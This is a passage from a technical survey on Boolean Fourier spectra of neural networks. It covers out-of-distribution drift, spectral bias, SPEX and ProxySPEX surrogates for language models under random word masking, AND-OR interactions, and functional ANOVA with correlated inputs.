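### Outputs that drift toward a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach one constant. This constant is close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that best prediction is the frequency of each class in the training labels.

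They tested this on eight datasets with image networks and DistilBERT, a small Transformer for text. The unfamiliar inputs included sketches of objects, blurred faces, and product reviews by new groups of users. To measure how unfamiliar a dataset was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs generally were to the constant.

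The constant depends on the training task as well as on the data. In one experiment on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network was trained to predict a reward, which was 1 for naming the right class, -4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The best constant prediction is -3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the photographs became noisier, the predictions approached these values and the system abstained more often. If the same happens on random strings, the degree-0 coefficient of such a network depends mostly on its reward scheme.

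Kang, Setlur and colleagues trace the drift to the network's later layers, whose weights respond mainly to the few directions that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs overlap less with these directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms dominate the output. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (2026) reports a related pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, where training aligned the output's sensitivity to a hidden layer with the directions that the layer's activity occupies.

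Some inputs are exceptions and move a network's outputs further from the constant. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters to cause mistakes, did this to an MNIST classifier. Impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, did it to a network that estimates age from faces. That network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

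The impulse-noise exception matters most for a uniform spectrum, because replacing every pixel of a black-and-white image with random black or white gives a uniformly random string. But the drift occurred for noisy CIFAR10 photographs, so the evidence on noise is mixed.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Novak and colleagues measured slopes, while Kang, Setlur and colleagues measured distance from a constant. A function can be close to a constant and still be as rough as possible. For example, $0.1 + 0.02\,\chi_S(x)$, with $S$ containing all 784 pixels, stays between 0.08 and 0.12. About 96% of its spectral weight is at degree 0, but its $\bar d$ is 784.

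Uniform fidelity excludes that 96%. A surrogate that always outputs 0.1 is never off by more than 0.02, yet its $R^2$ is 0. To score well, a surrogate would have to reproduce the network's tiny variations on noise. On real digits, the probability of a given class varies far more, from nearly 0 to nearly 1. A drift toward a constant therefore doesn't make a network easy to approximate by this measure.

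The conversion from scores to probabilities may produce both findings. Away from the data, a classifier that drifts toward predicting the class frequencies becomes less confident. Its probabilities are then closer to the constant, and they also respond more strongly to a given change in the scores.

Gaussian noise on a random ellipse resembles a random bit string much more than a sketch or a blurred face does. I would therefore give more weight to the ellipse results for the uniform spectrum, but calculating $\bar d$ from the constant sensitivity along the ellipses also requires the variance of the outputs.

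### Low frequency in the input space, high frequency along the data

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) used the ordinary Fourier transform, which splits a function of continuous inputs into waves. They found that ReLU networks fit low-frequency waves before high-frequency ones. They then studied data that lie on a curve.

Each curve is a flower shape in the plane with $L$ petals. The point at position $z$, between 0 and 1, lies at angle $2\pi z$ and distance $1 + \tfrac12\sin(2\pi L z)$ from the centre. The network receives only the point's two coordinates and is trained to output the value of a target wave at $z$. With more petals, the networks learned high-frequency target waves more easily.

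This happens because a low-frequency wave in the plane can have a high frequency along a winding curve. A wave with frequency vector $k$ in the plane has frequency $k \cdot \gamma'(z)$ along the curve at $z$, where $\gamma'(z)$ is the velocity of the point as $z$ increases. A winding curve is longer, so the point moves faster along it. On a flower with 20 petals, it moves up to ten times as fast as on a circle.

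A network can have a low-degree Fourier spectrum under uniform inputs and still depend in a complicated way on whatever generated the data. Boolean inputs give an exact example. Suppose that $k$ bits of each input vary freely and a further bit is always their product. A network that copies the further bit has degree 1 on the full cube, but degree $k$ as a function of the free bits, which determine the whole input in the data.

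Rahaman and colleagues also trained two networks on the same 20-petal classification task from different random starting weights. Both were almost perfectly accurate on the curve, but they differed considerably elsewhere in the plane. Uniform spectra computed over a square around the curve would reflect these differences.

An experiment on MNIST added waves of different frequencies to the training labels, because computing the Fourier coefficients directly was judged to take too much computation. Low-frequency waves harmed the network's predictions on held-out digits, while high-frequency waves did little harm early in training because the network had not yet fitted them. This supports the claim that networks fit low frequencies first on real images, but all the measurements were on digits.

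In a further experiment, Rahaman and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR10 and searched for paths between pairs of images that it puts in the same class, including adversarial images. For every pair they tried, they found a path along which the predicted class never changes, and these paths were on average only 3% longer than straight lines. However, the search was designed to find such paths, and a blend of two photographs is still far from random noise.

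### Spectra in small neighbourhoods of data points

*Rethink the Connections among Generalization, Memorization, and the Spectral Bias of DNNs* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2020) avoids a global spectrum because the exact formula for ReLU networks is impractical with high-dimensional inputs and the data points are too sparse to give an accurate estimate.

They computed local spectra instead. They recorded the network's raw scores at 128 evenly spaced points along a short, randomly oriented line through an image. A Fourier transform of these scores shows how quickly they vary along the line. The researchers averaged the results over 500 images and repeated this throughout training, on three image datasets with 10% of the training labels shuffled.

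The share of high frequencies grew while the networks memorised the wrong labels. It then shrank at about the time the error on test images began to fall for a second time, although the networks still fit those labels. The local spectra around training and test images did not differ significantly.

To explain the late decline, Zhang, Xiong and Wu built a small task that let them measure spectra on and off the data separately. The data lay on two perpendicular lines in three-dimensional space, one for each class, with one wrong label. They computed the on-data spectrum along one of these lines and the off-data spectrum along a line crossing it at a right angle. The on-data spectrum kept gaining fast waves as the network fitted the wrong label, while the off-data spectrum shifted toward slow waves once the network had memorised it.

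So the network became rougher on its data and smoother off them during the same training run. Novak and colleagues found the opposite contrast, although a wrong label forces the function to change sharply on the data, and the off-data line passes close to the training points.

The local spectra of the image networks cover a very small neighbourhood. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and each line extends a distance of 0.5 from the image. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 colour values, so moving that far changes a typical value by about 0.009. Two different black-and-white images with pixels of 0 and 1 are at least a distance of 1 apart, so a neighbourhood of this size around one of them contains no other point of the Boolean cube.

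### Testing theory from the uniform cube on MNIST and CIFAR10

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, started with the Boolean cube and then checked some of their findings on images. Their theory covers very wide networks, where a function $K(x,y)$, called the kernel, describes how a training step on input $y$ changes the output on input $x$. The kernel depends on whether all layers are trained or only the last.

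On the cube, the kernel is a function $\Phi(t)$ of the overlap $t = x \cdot y / n$ alone. The parities are its eigenfunctions, so training on uniform data adjusts each parity at a rate that depends only on its degree. For large $n$, the rate for degree $k$ scales as $n^{-k}$, as in the random-feature models that approach the min-degree interpolator.

The kernel also suggests what training on real images does to outputs on noise. A random string has an overlap with any fixed training image that averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.036 for 784 pixels. For such small overlaps,

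$$\Phi(t) \approx \Phi(0) + \Phi'(0)\,t + \tfrac12\Phi''(0)\,t^2.$$

The first term is a constant and the second is a weighted sum of single bits. The third is much smaller, because $t^2$ is typically about 0.001. Training therefore changes a very wide network's output on noise mainly at degrees 0 and 1, unless the contributions of different training images nearly cancel in those degrees. Two real images might have an overlap of 0.5, so $t^2$ would be 0.25 and the same network can be far from linear on its data.

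This argument favours flat behaviour, but it covers only the change from the starting function. Yang and Salman show that the starting function depends on the network's design. For a ReLU network with two hidden layers and seven input bits, constants account for more than 80% of the starting variance. A network with erf activation, 32 layers and large starting weights favours all odd degrees equally and starts as white noise among the functions that change sign when every bit is flipped.

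They compared their findings on the cube with three other settings: inputs spread evenly over a sphere, Gaussian inputs, and real images.

| Finding on the uniform cube | Sphere and Gaussian inputs | MNIST and CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| A random network's preference for simple functions depends on its design | Not tested | Not tested |
| Each target has a best network depth, which grows with its degree | Confirmed | A best depth exists, but its link to degree was not tested |
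| Training all layers works better for complex targets, and training only the last layer for the simplest | Confirmed | Not tested |
| The largest usable learning rate is about $1/\Phi(0)$ | Confirmed | Confirmed for centred and normalised images |

On both image datasets, the best depth was about five hidden layers when all layers were trained and one when only the last was trained. The findings about complex targets were not tested on these datasets because there is no agreed measure of how complex an image label is.

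The learning-rate prediction was very accurate for training the last layer, while for training all layers it was often too low but closely related to the true limit. It was less accurate when the images were prepared in other ways. The prediction uses only the kernel's largest eigenvalue, which belongs to the constant function, so its success on images does not show that the higher-degree part of the theory holds for them. Yang and Salman note that even ImageNet, with about 15 million images, is too small to detect the eigenvalues for degrees much above 5.

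### Newer work on Transformers

Recent measurements suggest that networks trained on images differ in how their sensitivity is spread across input directions. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) analysed the Jacobians of image encoders. In CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, a few input directions accounted for most of the sensitivity, whereas Barlow Twins was about equally sensitive in all directions. The closest Boolean equivalent of the first pattern is a function in which a few bits have most of the influence. That pattern would not determine the function's degree, because even a function of ten bits can have any degree up to 10.

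Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, directly analyze the Boolean spectra of chosen target functions. They construct a small Transformer that computes a given sum of parities and show that its error changes little when its parameters change slightly, provided the parities are few and of low degree. If training finds a solution that is at least as stable and has no larger weights, they can bound that solution's error on new inputs. For ten parities of two bits each, on 20-bit inputs, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples, or 0.8% of all possible inputs.

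The trained solutions were about a hundred times better than the construction on both counts. This helps explain why Transformers learn low-degree functions well. But the bound applies to new inputs from the same distribution as the training examples, so it doesn't limit how a Transformer trained on natural text or images behaves on inputs outside that distribution.

### From continuous inputs to bits

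The results on ellipses, drift toward a constant, flower-shaped curves and local spectra concern continuous inputs, so they apply to Boolean spectra only by analogy. Only the theories of Yang and Salman and of Lintilhac and Shaikh treat the Boolean cube directly, and neither paper computes the Boolean spectrum of a network trained on natural data.

The analogy can fail because a derivative describes a tiny change and a bit flip is a large one. For example, the function $x + 10\sin(\pi x)$ of a single input equals $x$ at -1 and +1, where the sine is 0, so on bits it has degree 1 and an influence of 1. Its derivative at both points is about -30. Using the derivative to estimate the effect of the bit would give the wrong sign, and squaring it to estimate the influence would give a value nearly 1,000 times too large.

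None of these studies measures both a uniform spectrum and an on-data spectrum for one network trained on natural data. The experiment with two perpendicular lines comes closest, but it uses an artificial task with three continuous inputs. Estimating $\bar d$ for a classifier of black-and-white digits would take only a few thousand pairs of random strings, and applying the same flips to real digits would measure the classifier's sensitivity near its data.

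## Tests of Fourier surrogates for language models under random masking

Researchers compute Boolean spectra for language models trained on natural text, but only for one text at a time. In SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, each bit is +1 if a word is kept and -1 if a placeholder replaces it. For a sentiment classifier, the function on the cube is the raw score for "positive". For a model that writes answers, the function measures how likely the model is to give the same answer to the masked text as it gave to the full text.

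The data support is then the single string that keeps every word. On-data $R^2$ is undefined because a single output has no variance. A researcher can still test whether the surrogate predicts the model's output on the original text and on versions with only a few words masked.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

For a text of 1,000 words, SPEX looks for the large coefficients with about 43,000 runs of the model.

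Kang and colleagues' method begins by drawing a random table of bits with eight rows and one column per word. Adding any combination of rows bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives a mask, so the table yields 256 masks. The researchers deliberately use so few masks that most parities are aliased. The parities fall into 256 groups, and a Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each group. If only a few coefficients are large, many groups contain exactly one of them, and the group's sum is then close to that coefficient.

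The sum does not identify the coefficient's parity, so SPEX repeats the 256 runs after switching a fixed set of words in every mask, from kept to masked or the reverse. The switch reverses the coefficient's sign if its parity contains an odd number of the switched words. For example, switching words 2 and 3 reverses the sign of the coefficient for the parity of words 2 and 5, but switching words 2 and 5 does not. Repeating this with many different sets of words gives a list of signs that identifies the parity. The sets come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code used in digital communications, so a standard decoder can still identify the parity if smaller coefficients in the group have corrupted a few signs.

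SPEX uses three random tables. Whenever it decodes a parity, it subtracts that parity's contribution from the matching group in each table. This can leave another large coefficient alone in its group, so SPEX keeps searching until it finds no new parities. The surrogate is the weighted sum of the parities found. For texts of 974 to 1,992 words, SPEX uses 256 masks per table and runs each mask in 56 switched or unswitched versions, for a total of 43,008 runs.

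The code also limits the degree of the surrogate. In the experiments, the decoder is guaranteed to succeed only if the number of words in the parity plus the number of corrupted signs is at most five, so SPEX will not normally find a parity of six or more words, however large its coefficient. Evidence that the model itself has low degree therefore has to come from how much of the model's variation the surrogate reproduces, not from the surrogate's low degree.

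### Scores on random masks

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets. "Sentiment" consists of film reviews, which DistilBERT classified as positive or negative. DROP contains questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA has questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, answered the questions in both. The inputs were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences.

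The table gives the average uniform $R^2$, computed from 10,000 random masks per text, for SPEX and for two surrogates that only add up the effects of single inputs. The Banzhaf surrogate is fitted to random masks. The SHAP surrogate uses Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's reward among its members.

| Dataset | Inputs per text | SPEX | Banzhaf | SHAP | Parities in the SPEX surrogate |
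|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 370 |
| Sentiment | 128–255 | 0.82 | 0.63 | -3.94 | 114 |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | -17.31 | 82 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | -0.07 | 77 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.48 | -0.23 | 36 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | -1.09 | 108 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | -0.31 | 73 |

Apart from estimation error, the Banzhaf score is the share of nonconstant weight in a model's uniform spectrum that lies at degree 1. Single words therefore carry more than half of this weight for film reviews but as little as 29% for DROP. On the longest reviews, SPEX scored 0.71 with fewer parities than there were words. Up to 29% of the weight is still missing there, and we cannot tell from the score whether it lies in many small low-degree coefficients or in parities too large for the decoder.

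### What a random mask tests

A random mask of a 1,000-word text keeps about 500 words, with a standard deviation of about 16. Fewer than one mask in a billion keeps 600 or more, and among 10,000 masks, the one that keeps the most words will typically keep about 560. The probability that a mask keeps every word is $2^{-1000}$. The score for a long text is therefore based on versions with about half the words missing.

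Random masking leaves the original text intact more often when the text is short. A text of eight words has only 256 versions, so the original comes up about 39 times in 10,000 random masks. The SPEX score of 1.00 on the shortest reviews is therefore good evidence about the reviews as written, at least for those near the lower end of the length range.

Half-masked text is also less alien than the random pixels of earlier sections. The remaining words are real words in their original order, and a person could often tell from every other word whether a reviewer liked a film. But a surrogate that works on such texts can still fail on the original, because of how the coefficients combine there. Every parity equals +1 when all bits are +1, so

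$$f(1,\dots,1) = \sum_S \hat f(S).$$

On a random mask, about half of the parities are negative, so small coefficients mostly cancel, whereas on the original text they add up. Suppose a surrogate leaves out a million of the model's coefficients, each equal to 0.0001. Their squares sum to 0.01, so together they typically change the model's output by about 0.1 on a random mask, but by 100 on the original text.

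The SHAP scores suggest that something like this happens in practice. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the original text and on the fully masked one. In terms of the spectrum, the two kinds of value for word $i$ are

$$\text{Banzhaf}_i = 2\hat f(\{i\}), \qquad \text{Shapley}_i = 2\sum_{S \ni i,\ |S|\ \text{odd}} \frac{\hat f(S)}{|S|}.$$

If the model only added up single-word effects, these would be equal and the two surrogates would score the same. Instead, the SHAP surrogate scores -17.31 on the longest reviews, much worse than predicting a constant. Kang and colleagues explain that Shapley values are designed to reproduce the output on the unmasked text rather than on randomly masked text. Some of the gap may be sampling error, since Shapley values for more than 1,000 words are hard to estimate. The rest of the gap would mean that no sum of single-word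 effects fits the half-masked reviews as well as the unmasked and fully masked ones.

### A 100-word example

Suppose a text has 100 words and the model's output is

$$f(x) = x_1 + 5\,B(x),$$

where $B(x)$ is 1 if the mask keeps at least 90 words and 0 otherwise. Such a model responds to one word, and gives a bonus to any text that looks nearly complete.

The bonus applies to about 19 trillion of the $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ versions of the text, including every version that masks ten words or fewer. A random mask produces one of these versions with probability $1.5 \times 10^{-17}$. The surrogate $x_1$ therefore has a mean squared error of $25 \times 1.5 \times 10^{-17}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, and its uniform $R^2$ is 1 to fifteen decimal places. On the original text, however, it predicts 1 while the model outputs 6.

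Sampling more random masks would not help, because at a million runs per second it would take about 2,000 years on average to draw one that receives the bonus. A bigger bonus would also be hard to notice, since it would have to be about 26 million to reduce the $R^2$ to 0.99.

The example is artificial, but a language model could plausibly behave differently on nearly complete text than on text with half its words replaced by placeholders. It learned from complete text, and the placeholders themselves may affect its output.

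### The removal test

Kang and colleagues also used a test that starts from the original text. For a given number $r$, the surrogate chooses which $r$ inputs to mask so as to change its own prediction the most. The researchers mask those inputs and measure the change in the model's output:

$$\mathrm{Rem}(r) = \frac{|f(1,\dots,1) - f(m_r)|}{|f(1,\dots,1)|},$$

where $m_r$ is the chosen mask. A higher value is better. As long as $r$ is small compared with the length of the text, both outputs in the formula come from nearly complete texts.

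The removal test can catch errors that random masks miss. If the bonus in the 100-word model is $5x_2$ instead of 5, the surrogate $x_1$ still has a uniform $R^2$ of almost exactly 1. The test masks word 1, the only word in the surrogate, which lowers the output from 6 to 4. Masking word 2 would have lowered it to -4, so the surrogate scores 1/3 when the best possible score is 5/3.

With the constant bonus, however, the same surrogate gets a perfect score for $r = 1$, because word 1 is the right word to mask, even though the surrogate's prediction for the original text is off by 5. The removal test uses the surrogate only to choose words, so the score stays the same if all the predictions are off by the same constant or factor, or even if their signs are reversed.

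$R^2$ and the removal test mostly rank the tested methods alike. On longer texts, SPEX beat the single-input methods on both. On texts of 32 to 63 inputs, its closest competitor was a degree-2 surrogate fitted to random masks. SPEX had a higher $R^2$ than this surrogate on Sentiment (0.93 against 0.90) and DROP (0.58 against 0.53). In the removal test, it matched the surrogate on Sentiment and did better on DROP. On HotpotQA, the surrogate had a slightly higher $R^2$ (0.59 against 0.57), but SPEX did better in the removal test.

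This agreement makes a complete reversal near the original text unlikely for these models, but it does not show that the surrogates predict the right outputs there.

Two further results concern intact or nearly intact text. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, the largest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three sentences that people had marked as needed to answer the question. The other result uses a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative single-word effects to many words in the last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain. Removing that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though the warning is a reason not to pull. The spectrum from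 random masks correctly predicted the effect of a small edit here, but this is only one case.

Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, are cautious about this evidence, although Yu helped create SPEX. They grade explanation methods on five levels of evidence and find that SPEX partly meets three, including faithfulness to the model and comparison with expert knowledge. It does not address the other two, which require that different users draw the same stable conclusions and that new experiments confirm the method's findings. They also note that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets. They criticize the HotpotQA comparison because people marked a flat list of relevant text, whereas SPEX returns interactions.

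### Boosted trees in place of codes

*ProxySPEX* replaces the codes with a simpler procedure. It draws masks uniformly at random, runs the model on them, and fits gradient boosted trees to the outputs. These are decision trees added one after another, each correcting the remaining errors of the trees before it. The spectrum of a tree follows exactly from its structure. If the top question asks about word $i$, the tree is

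$$t(x) = \frac{1+x_i}{2}\,t_{\text{kept}}(x) + \frac{1-x_i}{2}\,t_{\text{masked}}(x),$$

where the two smaller trees handle the two answers. Each parity in the smaller trees keeps the average of its two coefficients, and half their difference goes to the parity with $x_i$ added. Repeating this down the tree gives all its coefficients, and ProxySPEX keeps the largest.

Trees suit this task because large interactions in language models tend to come with smaller ones inside them. The researchers took the largest coefficients of SPEX surrogates for 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. For each interaction, they removed one input at a time and checked whether the smaller interaction was also on the list, which it was in more than 80% of cases. The trees did badly on artificial functions without this structure, such as a sum of ten random five-way parities.

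ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX for the same $R^2$, and its $R^2$ was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear surrogate. These scores were again measured on 1,000 uniform masks per text. In the removal test, ProxySPEX beat the linear surrogate on all four datasets. SPEX beat it only on film reviews, because the other comparisons gave SPEX too few masks. The $R^2$ results were similar, with SPEX competitive with the linear surrogate only at the larger numbers of masks. All three methods learned from masks that keep about half of the inputs, so the comparison can't show whether a surrogate fitted to lightly masked text would have done better.

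Another experiment in the same paper changes the masking rate, but it masks parts of the network instead of words. Each bit records whether one of 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is switched on. Attention heads are the units through which a Transformer combines information from different positions. ProxySPEX fitted a surrogate to the model's accuracy on history questions, using 5,000 random subsets of the heads. The surrogate was then used to choose which heads to keep at three fixed levels of pruning. The resulting models were more accurate on new questions than models pruned with a linear surrogate or with the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size. Like the removal test, this experiment checks the surrogate's choices, not its predicted accuracies.

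### Fourier surrogates for SHAP values

Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2025) use a Fourier surrogate to compute SHAP values in *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation*. Their models predict properties of proteins and the running time of a program, so the surrogate's input bits encode features of the data rather than which parts of a text are masked. One surrogate therefore works for every input to the model.

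A SHAP value, as they define it, compares the input with rows from a background dataset. For each row, the method replaces the row's features one by one, in random order, with those of the input. A feature's SHAP value is the change in the prediction when that feature is replaced, averaged over orders and background rows.

For a single parity, this average has a simple formula. Replacing one of the parity's bits reverses its sign if the two rows differ in that bit, and otherwise has no effect. If the rows differ in $m$ of the parity's bits, the successive changes alternate between +2 and -2. Each of these $m$ bits is equally likely to be replaced in any position, so its average change is 0 if $m$ is even and has size $2/m$ if $m$ is odd. Adding the results for all parities gives the surrogate's exact SHAP values. Once the surrogate is available, this is 10 to 10,000 times faster than a standard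 sampling method.

Gorji and colleagues evaluate the surrogate and its SHAP values on different inputs. They measure the surrogate's $R^2$ on uniformly random strings. They then compare its SHAP values with those from a sampling method run until its values settled, and this comparison depends on mixtures of real rows. For the GB1 protein, each row sets only four of 80 bits, so a mixture of two rows sets at most eight. A uniformly random string sets about 40, and the chance that it sets eight or fewer is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. The $R^2$ is therefore measured on none of the strings that determine the SHAP values.

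The separate test of the SHAP values fills this gap, and keeping more parities improved both scores. The improvement is unsurprising for GB1, because the model was a set of trees of limited depth, which a sparse surrogate can represent exactly. The network trained on running times is a better test because it has no such limit. Even for that network, the test covers mixtures of real rows, many of which have invalid one-hot codes, but not the surrogate's predictions on the real rows themselves.

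### AND-OR interactions

Another group of papers avoids sampling by using texts short enough to run the model on every masked version. They write the output as a sum of AND interactions, each of which adds a fixed amount whenever the model sees all the words in a set. In "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner, the amount for "green" and "hand" is

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{green}) - v(\text{hand}) + v(\text{neither}),$$

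where $v$ is the model's output with all other words masked. Larger sets follow the same pattern of alternating signs.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem that these sums match the model exactly on all $2^n$ versions. The theorem holds for any function on the cube, even a list of random numbers, because the sum has one coefficient to choose for each output it must match. The informative claim is that a few interactions are enough. After adding OR interactions, which count when the model sees at least one word in a set, Qin and colleagues found that the largest 3% to 5% of interactions leave little error across all masked versions. A question and answer options totaling 13 words have 16,384 interactions, so 3% is still about 490.

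A surrogate that includes all interactions also matches the model on the original text. If a researcher drops the small interactions, an average over all versions again gives the original little influence, because it is only one of the 8,192 versions of a 13-word text.

The experiments of Qin and colleagues also show that a model's response to masked versions of a question can change a great deal while its answer to the full question stays the same. They gave 50 language models the same multiple-choice questions with trivial changes to the format, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Even when a model's answer did not change, most of its large interactions reversed their sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

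Part of this instability may come from how interactions are calculated. An interaction among ten words is a signed sum of 1,024 outputs, so if each output shifts slightly and independently, the interaction shifts by about 32 times as much. Consistent with this, interactions among many words were the least stable. The score behind an answer can also change while the answer stays the same.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, tracked AND-OR interactions while they fine-tuned language models on new tasks. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, training removed many interactions among large numbers of words. The positive and negative effects of these interactions largely cancelled. Later, training introduced new interactions that also involved many words.

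Every AND and OR interaction is active on the original text, so effects that cancel each other contribute little to the output. When the text is masked, only some interactions are active, and their effects need not cancel. Much of what Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe as the removal of noise may therefore be a change in how the models respond to masked text. That change could still matter for new texts, and they found that the later, overfitted interactions appeared as the gap between training and test error grew.

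This approach requires $2^n$ runs of the model, so researchers keep $n$ small by allowing only a few selected words to be masked. A small $n$ also has the advantage of keeping every masked version close to the original text. If 13 words of a 1,000-word text can be masked, every version keeps at least 987 words. The resulting spectrum describes the model near the original text, but only for those 13 words.

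### Models trained with masks, and other masking rates

Some models' prior training on masked text is a weak defence of random masking. DistilBERT belongs to the BERT family, which is trained to fill in hidden words. But BERT's standard training hides about 15% of a text, which would leave 850 words out of 1,000, 22 standard deviations above the average for a random mask. SPEX also replaced words with the token for unknown words, not the one that marks a hidden word in training. The defence does not apply to the Llama models, which were trained to predict the next word of ordinary text.

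A better answer is to choose masks that keep more of the text. LIME, a widely used method for fitting linear surrogates, gives more weight to masked versions closer to the original text. This weighting alone does little for a long text if the masks come from the uniform distribution, because the sample contains no lightly masked versions. *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations* (2022), which Kang and colleagues cite for their $R^2$ score, also proposes a localized version of Harmonica, an algorithm for learning sparse Fourier expansions.

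A researcher can also keep each word with a probability $p$ above one half. In the 100-word example, masks with $p = 0.95$ earn the bonus 99% of the time. The surrogate $x_1$ has an $R^2$ of almost exactly 1 at $p = 0.5$ but about -50 at $p = 0.95$. Game theorists call the corresponding scores weighted Banzhaf values. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) applies them to models that match images with text and defines a measure called p-faithfulness. The $R^2$ scores published for SPEX and ProxySPEX are all for $p = 0.5$.

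ProxySPEX would be easier than SPEX to adapt to other masking rates, because boosted trees can learn from any set of masks. SPEX relies on masks that are built by adding rows of random bits and that keep each word about half the time. At other rates, the parities are also correlated, so their squared coefficients no longer add up to the variance of the output.

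## Decompositions computed under the data distribution

The Fourier expansion relies on weighting all strings equally. Functional ANOVA, a more general decomposition from statistics, allows unequal weights. It splits a function into a constant, an effect for each variable and interactions among groups of variables. Wassily Hoeffding introduced it in 1948 for independent inputs, and others later extended it to dependent ones.

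In *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables* (2007), the statistician Giles Hooker objected that when inputs are dependent, common diagnostics can overemphasize a function's behaviour in regions of very low probability. A machine learning model may extrapolate poorly there, so the generalized functional ANOVA gives more weight to regions where data are dense.

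### What counts as an interaction

Functional ANOVA writes a function as

$$f(x) = \sum_S f_S(x_S),$$

where $x_S$ stands for the bits in $S$ and the component $f_S$ depends on those bits only. Without a further rule, many such splits exist. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, show this with two bits written as 0 and 1. Since $x_1$ OR $x_2$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ minus $x_1$ AND $x_2$, anyone can rewrite an AND interaction as an OR interaction of the opposite sign plus single-bit effects. The outputs stay the same, but the two versions suggest contradictory readings of the model.

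Hierarchical orthogonality removes this freedom. It requires

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f_S(x_S)\,g(x_T)\right] = 0$$

for every proper subset $T$ of $S$ and every function $g$ of the bits in $T$, with the average taken under the data distribution. A two-bit interaction must therefore average to zero and be uncorrelated with anything that either bit could predict alone.

For a model built from tables, such as a set of decision trees, Lengerich and colleagues enforce the rule by subtracting the weighted average of each row of an interaction table and adding it to the matching single-variable effect. They do the same with the columns and repeat until every average is zero, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. With equal weights on all four combinations of two bits, the interaction that remains for both AND and OR is a parity with a coefficient of size 1/4.

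If the bits are independent fair coin tosses, $f_S$ is $\hat f(S)\chi_S$, as Ferrere and colleagues point out, so the Fourier expansion is the functional ANOVA under the uniform distribution.

### Two correlated bits

Suppose two bits each equal +1 half the time and have correlation $\rho$, so that each pair of values has probability $(1 + \rho x_1x_2)/4$. Let the network compute $f(x) = x_1x_2$. The average of $f$ is now $\rho$ instead of 0, and the decomposition is

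$$x_1x_2 = \rho + (x_1x_2 - \rho).$$

The part in brackets is the interaction. Its product with $x_1$ is $x_2 - \rho x_1$, which averages to zero, and its product with $x_2$ also averages to zero, so there are no single-bit effects. The interaction has variance $1 - \rho^2$.

| Correlation $\rho$ | How often the bits agree | Mean square in the constant | Mean square in the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
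| 0 | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.81 | 0.19 |

The network is the same in every row. Under the uniform distribution, its function is a pure interaction. At $\rho = 0.9$, the constant accounts for 81% of the mean square, because the network outputs +1 on 95% of its inputs.

Biased bits also change the decomposition. *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (2020) states that a product of two variables is a pure interaction only if they are uncorrelated and have mean zero. If two independent bits both have mean $m$, their product contains the single-bit effects $m(x_1 - m)$ and $m(x_2 - m)$. For $m = -0.9$, the average bit value in a GB1 sequence, these two effects account for 90% of the product's variance.

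Correlation also means that Parseval's identity no longer holds. Take the AND of the two fair bits, with outputs 1 and 0. Its decomposition is

$$\frac{1+\rho}{4} + \frac{x_1}{4} + \frac{x_2}{4} + \frac{x_1x_2 - \rho}{4}.$$

The interaction accounts for a third of the variance at $\rho = 0$ but less than 5% at $\rho = 0.9$. At $\rho = 0.9$, the variances of the three nonconstant components add up to only 0.137, although the variance of the function is 0.249. The difference comes from the correlation between the two single-bit effects, and there is no rule for which bit to attribute it to.

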